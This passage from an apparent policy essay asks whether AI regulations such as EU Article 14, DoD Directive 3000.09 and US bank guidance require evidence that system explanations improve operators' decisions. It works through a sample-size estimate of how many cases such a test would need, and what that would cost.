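None of these provisions explicitly requires anyone to show that explanations improve operators' decisions. Article 14 comes closest in Europe, because a regulator could argue that oversight is not effective if staff accept most of a system's mistakes. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is hard to define when oversight is effective or when an overseer understands enough, and that tests of compliance are likely to be complex.

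Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of the weapon system, and those tests could include its operators. The system as a whole could still pass even if its explanations made the operators perform worse. The US bank guidance recommends comparing a model's output with what later happened, but this tests the model, not the officer who read its explanation.

Lenders owe refused borrowers a true reason even if giving it never improves a lending decision, so they shouldn't have to show that explanations for applicants improve decisions. Explanations for operators are meant to improve decisions, and a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that they do.

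How much evidence would that take? Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the correct rejection rate from 60% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of wrong recommendations it needs with each display is roughly:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 353

If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the test would need about 3,530 cases with the explanation and 3,530 without. Payment fraud analysts could review them all in under 120 hours at a minute per case. Money-laundering investigators who spend an hour on each case would need about 7,000 hours, or roughly four years of one person's work. The formula treats every decision as independent, so a test with only a few operators would need more cases.

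A large merchant could afford such a test, but a small bank probably couldn't. Regulators could instead require the software's supplier to run it, using cases pooled from several banks. Planting extra mistakes would shorten the test, but operators who expect more mistakes may check more carefully than they do at work.
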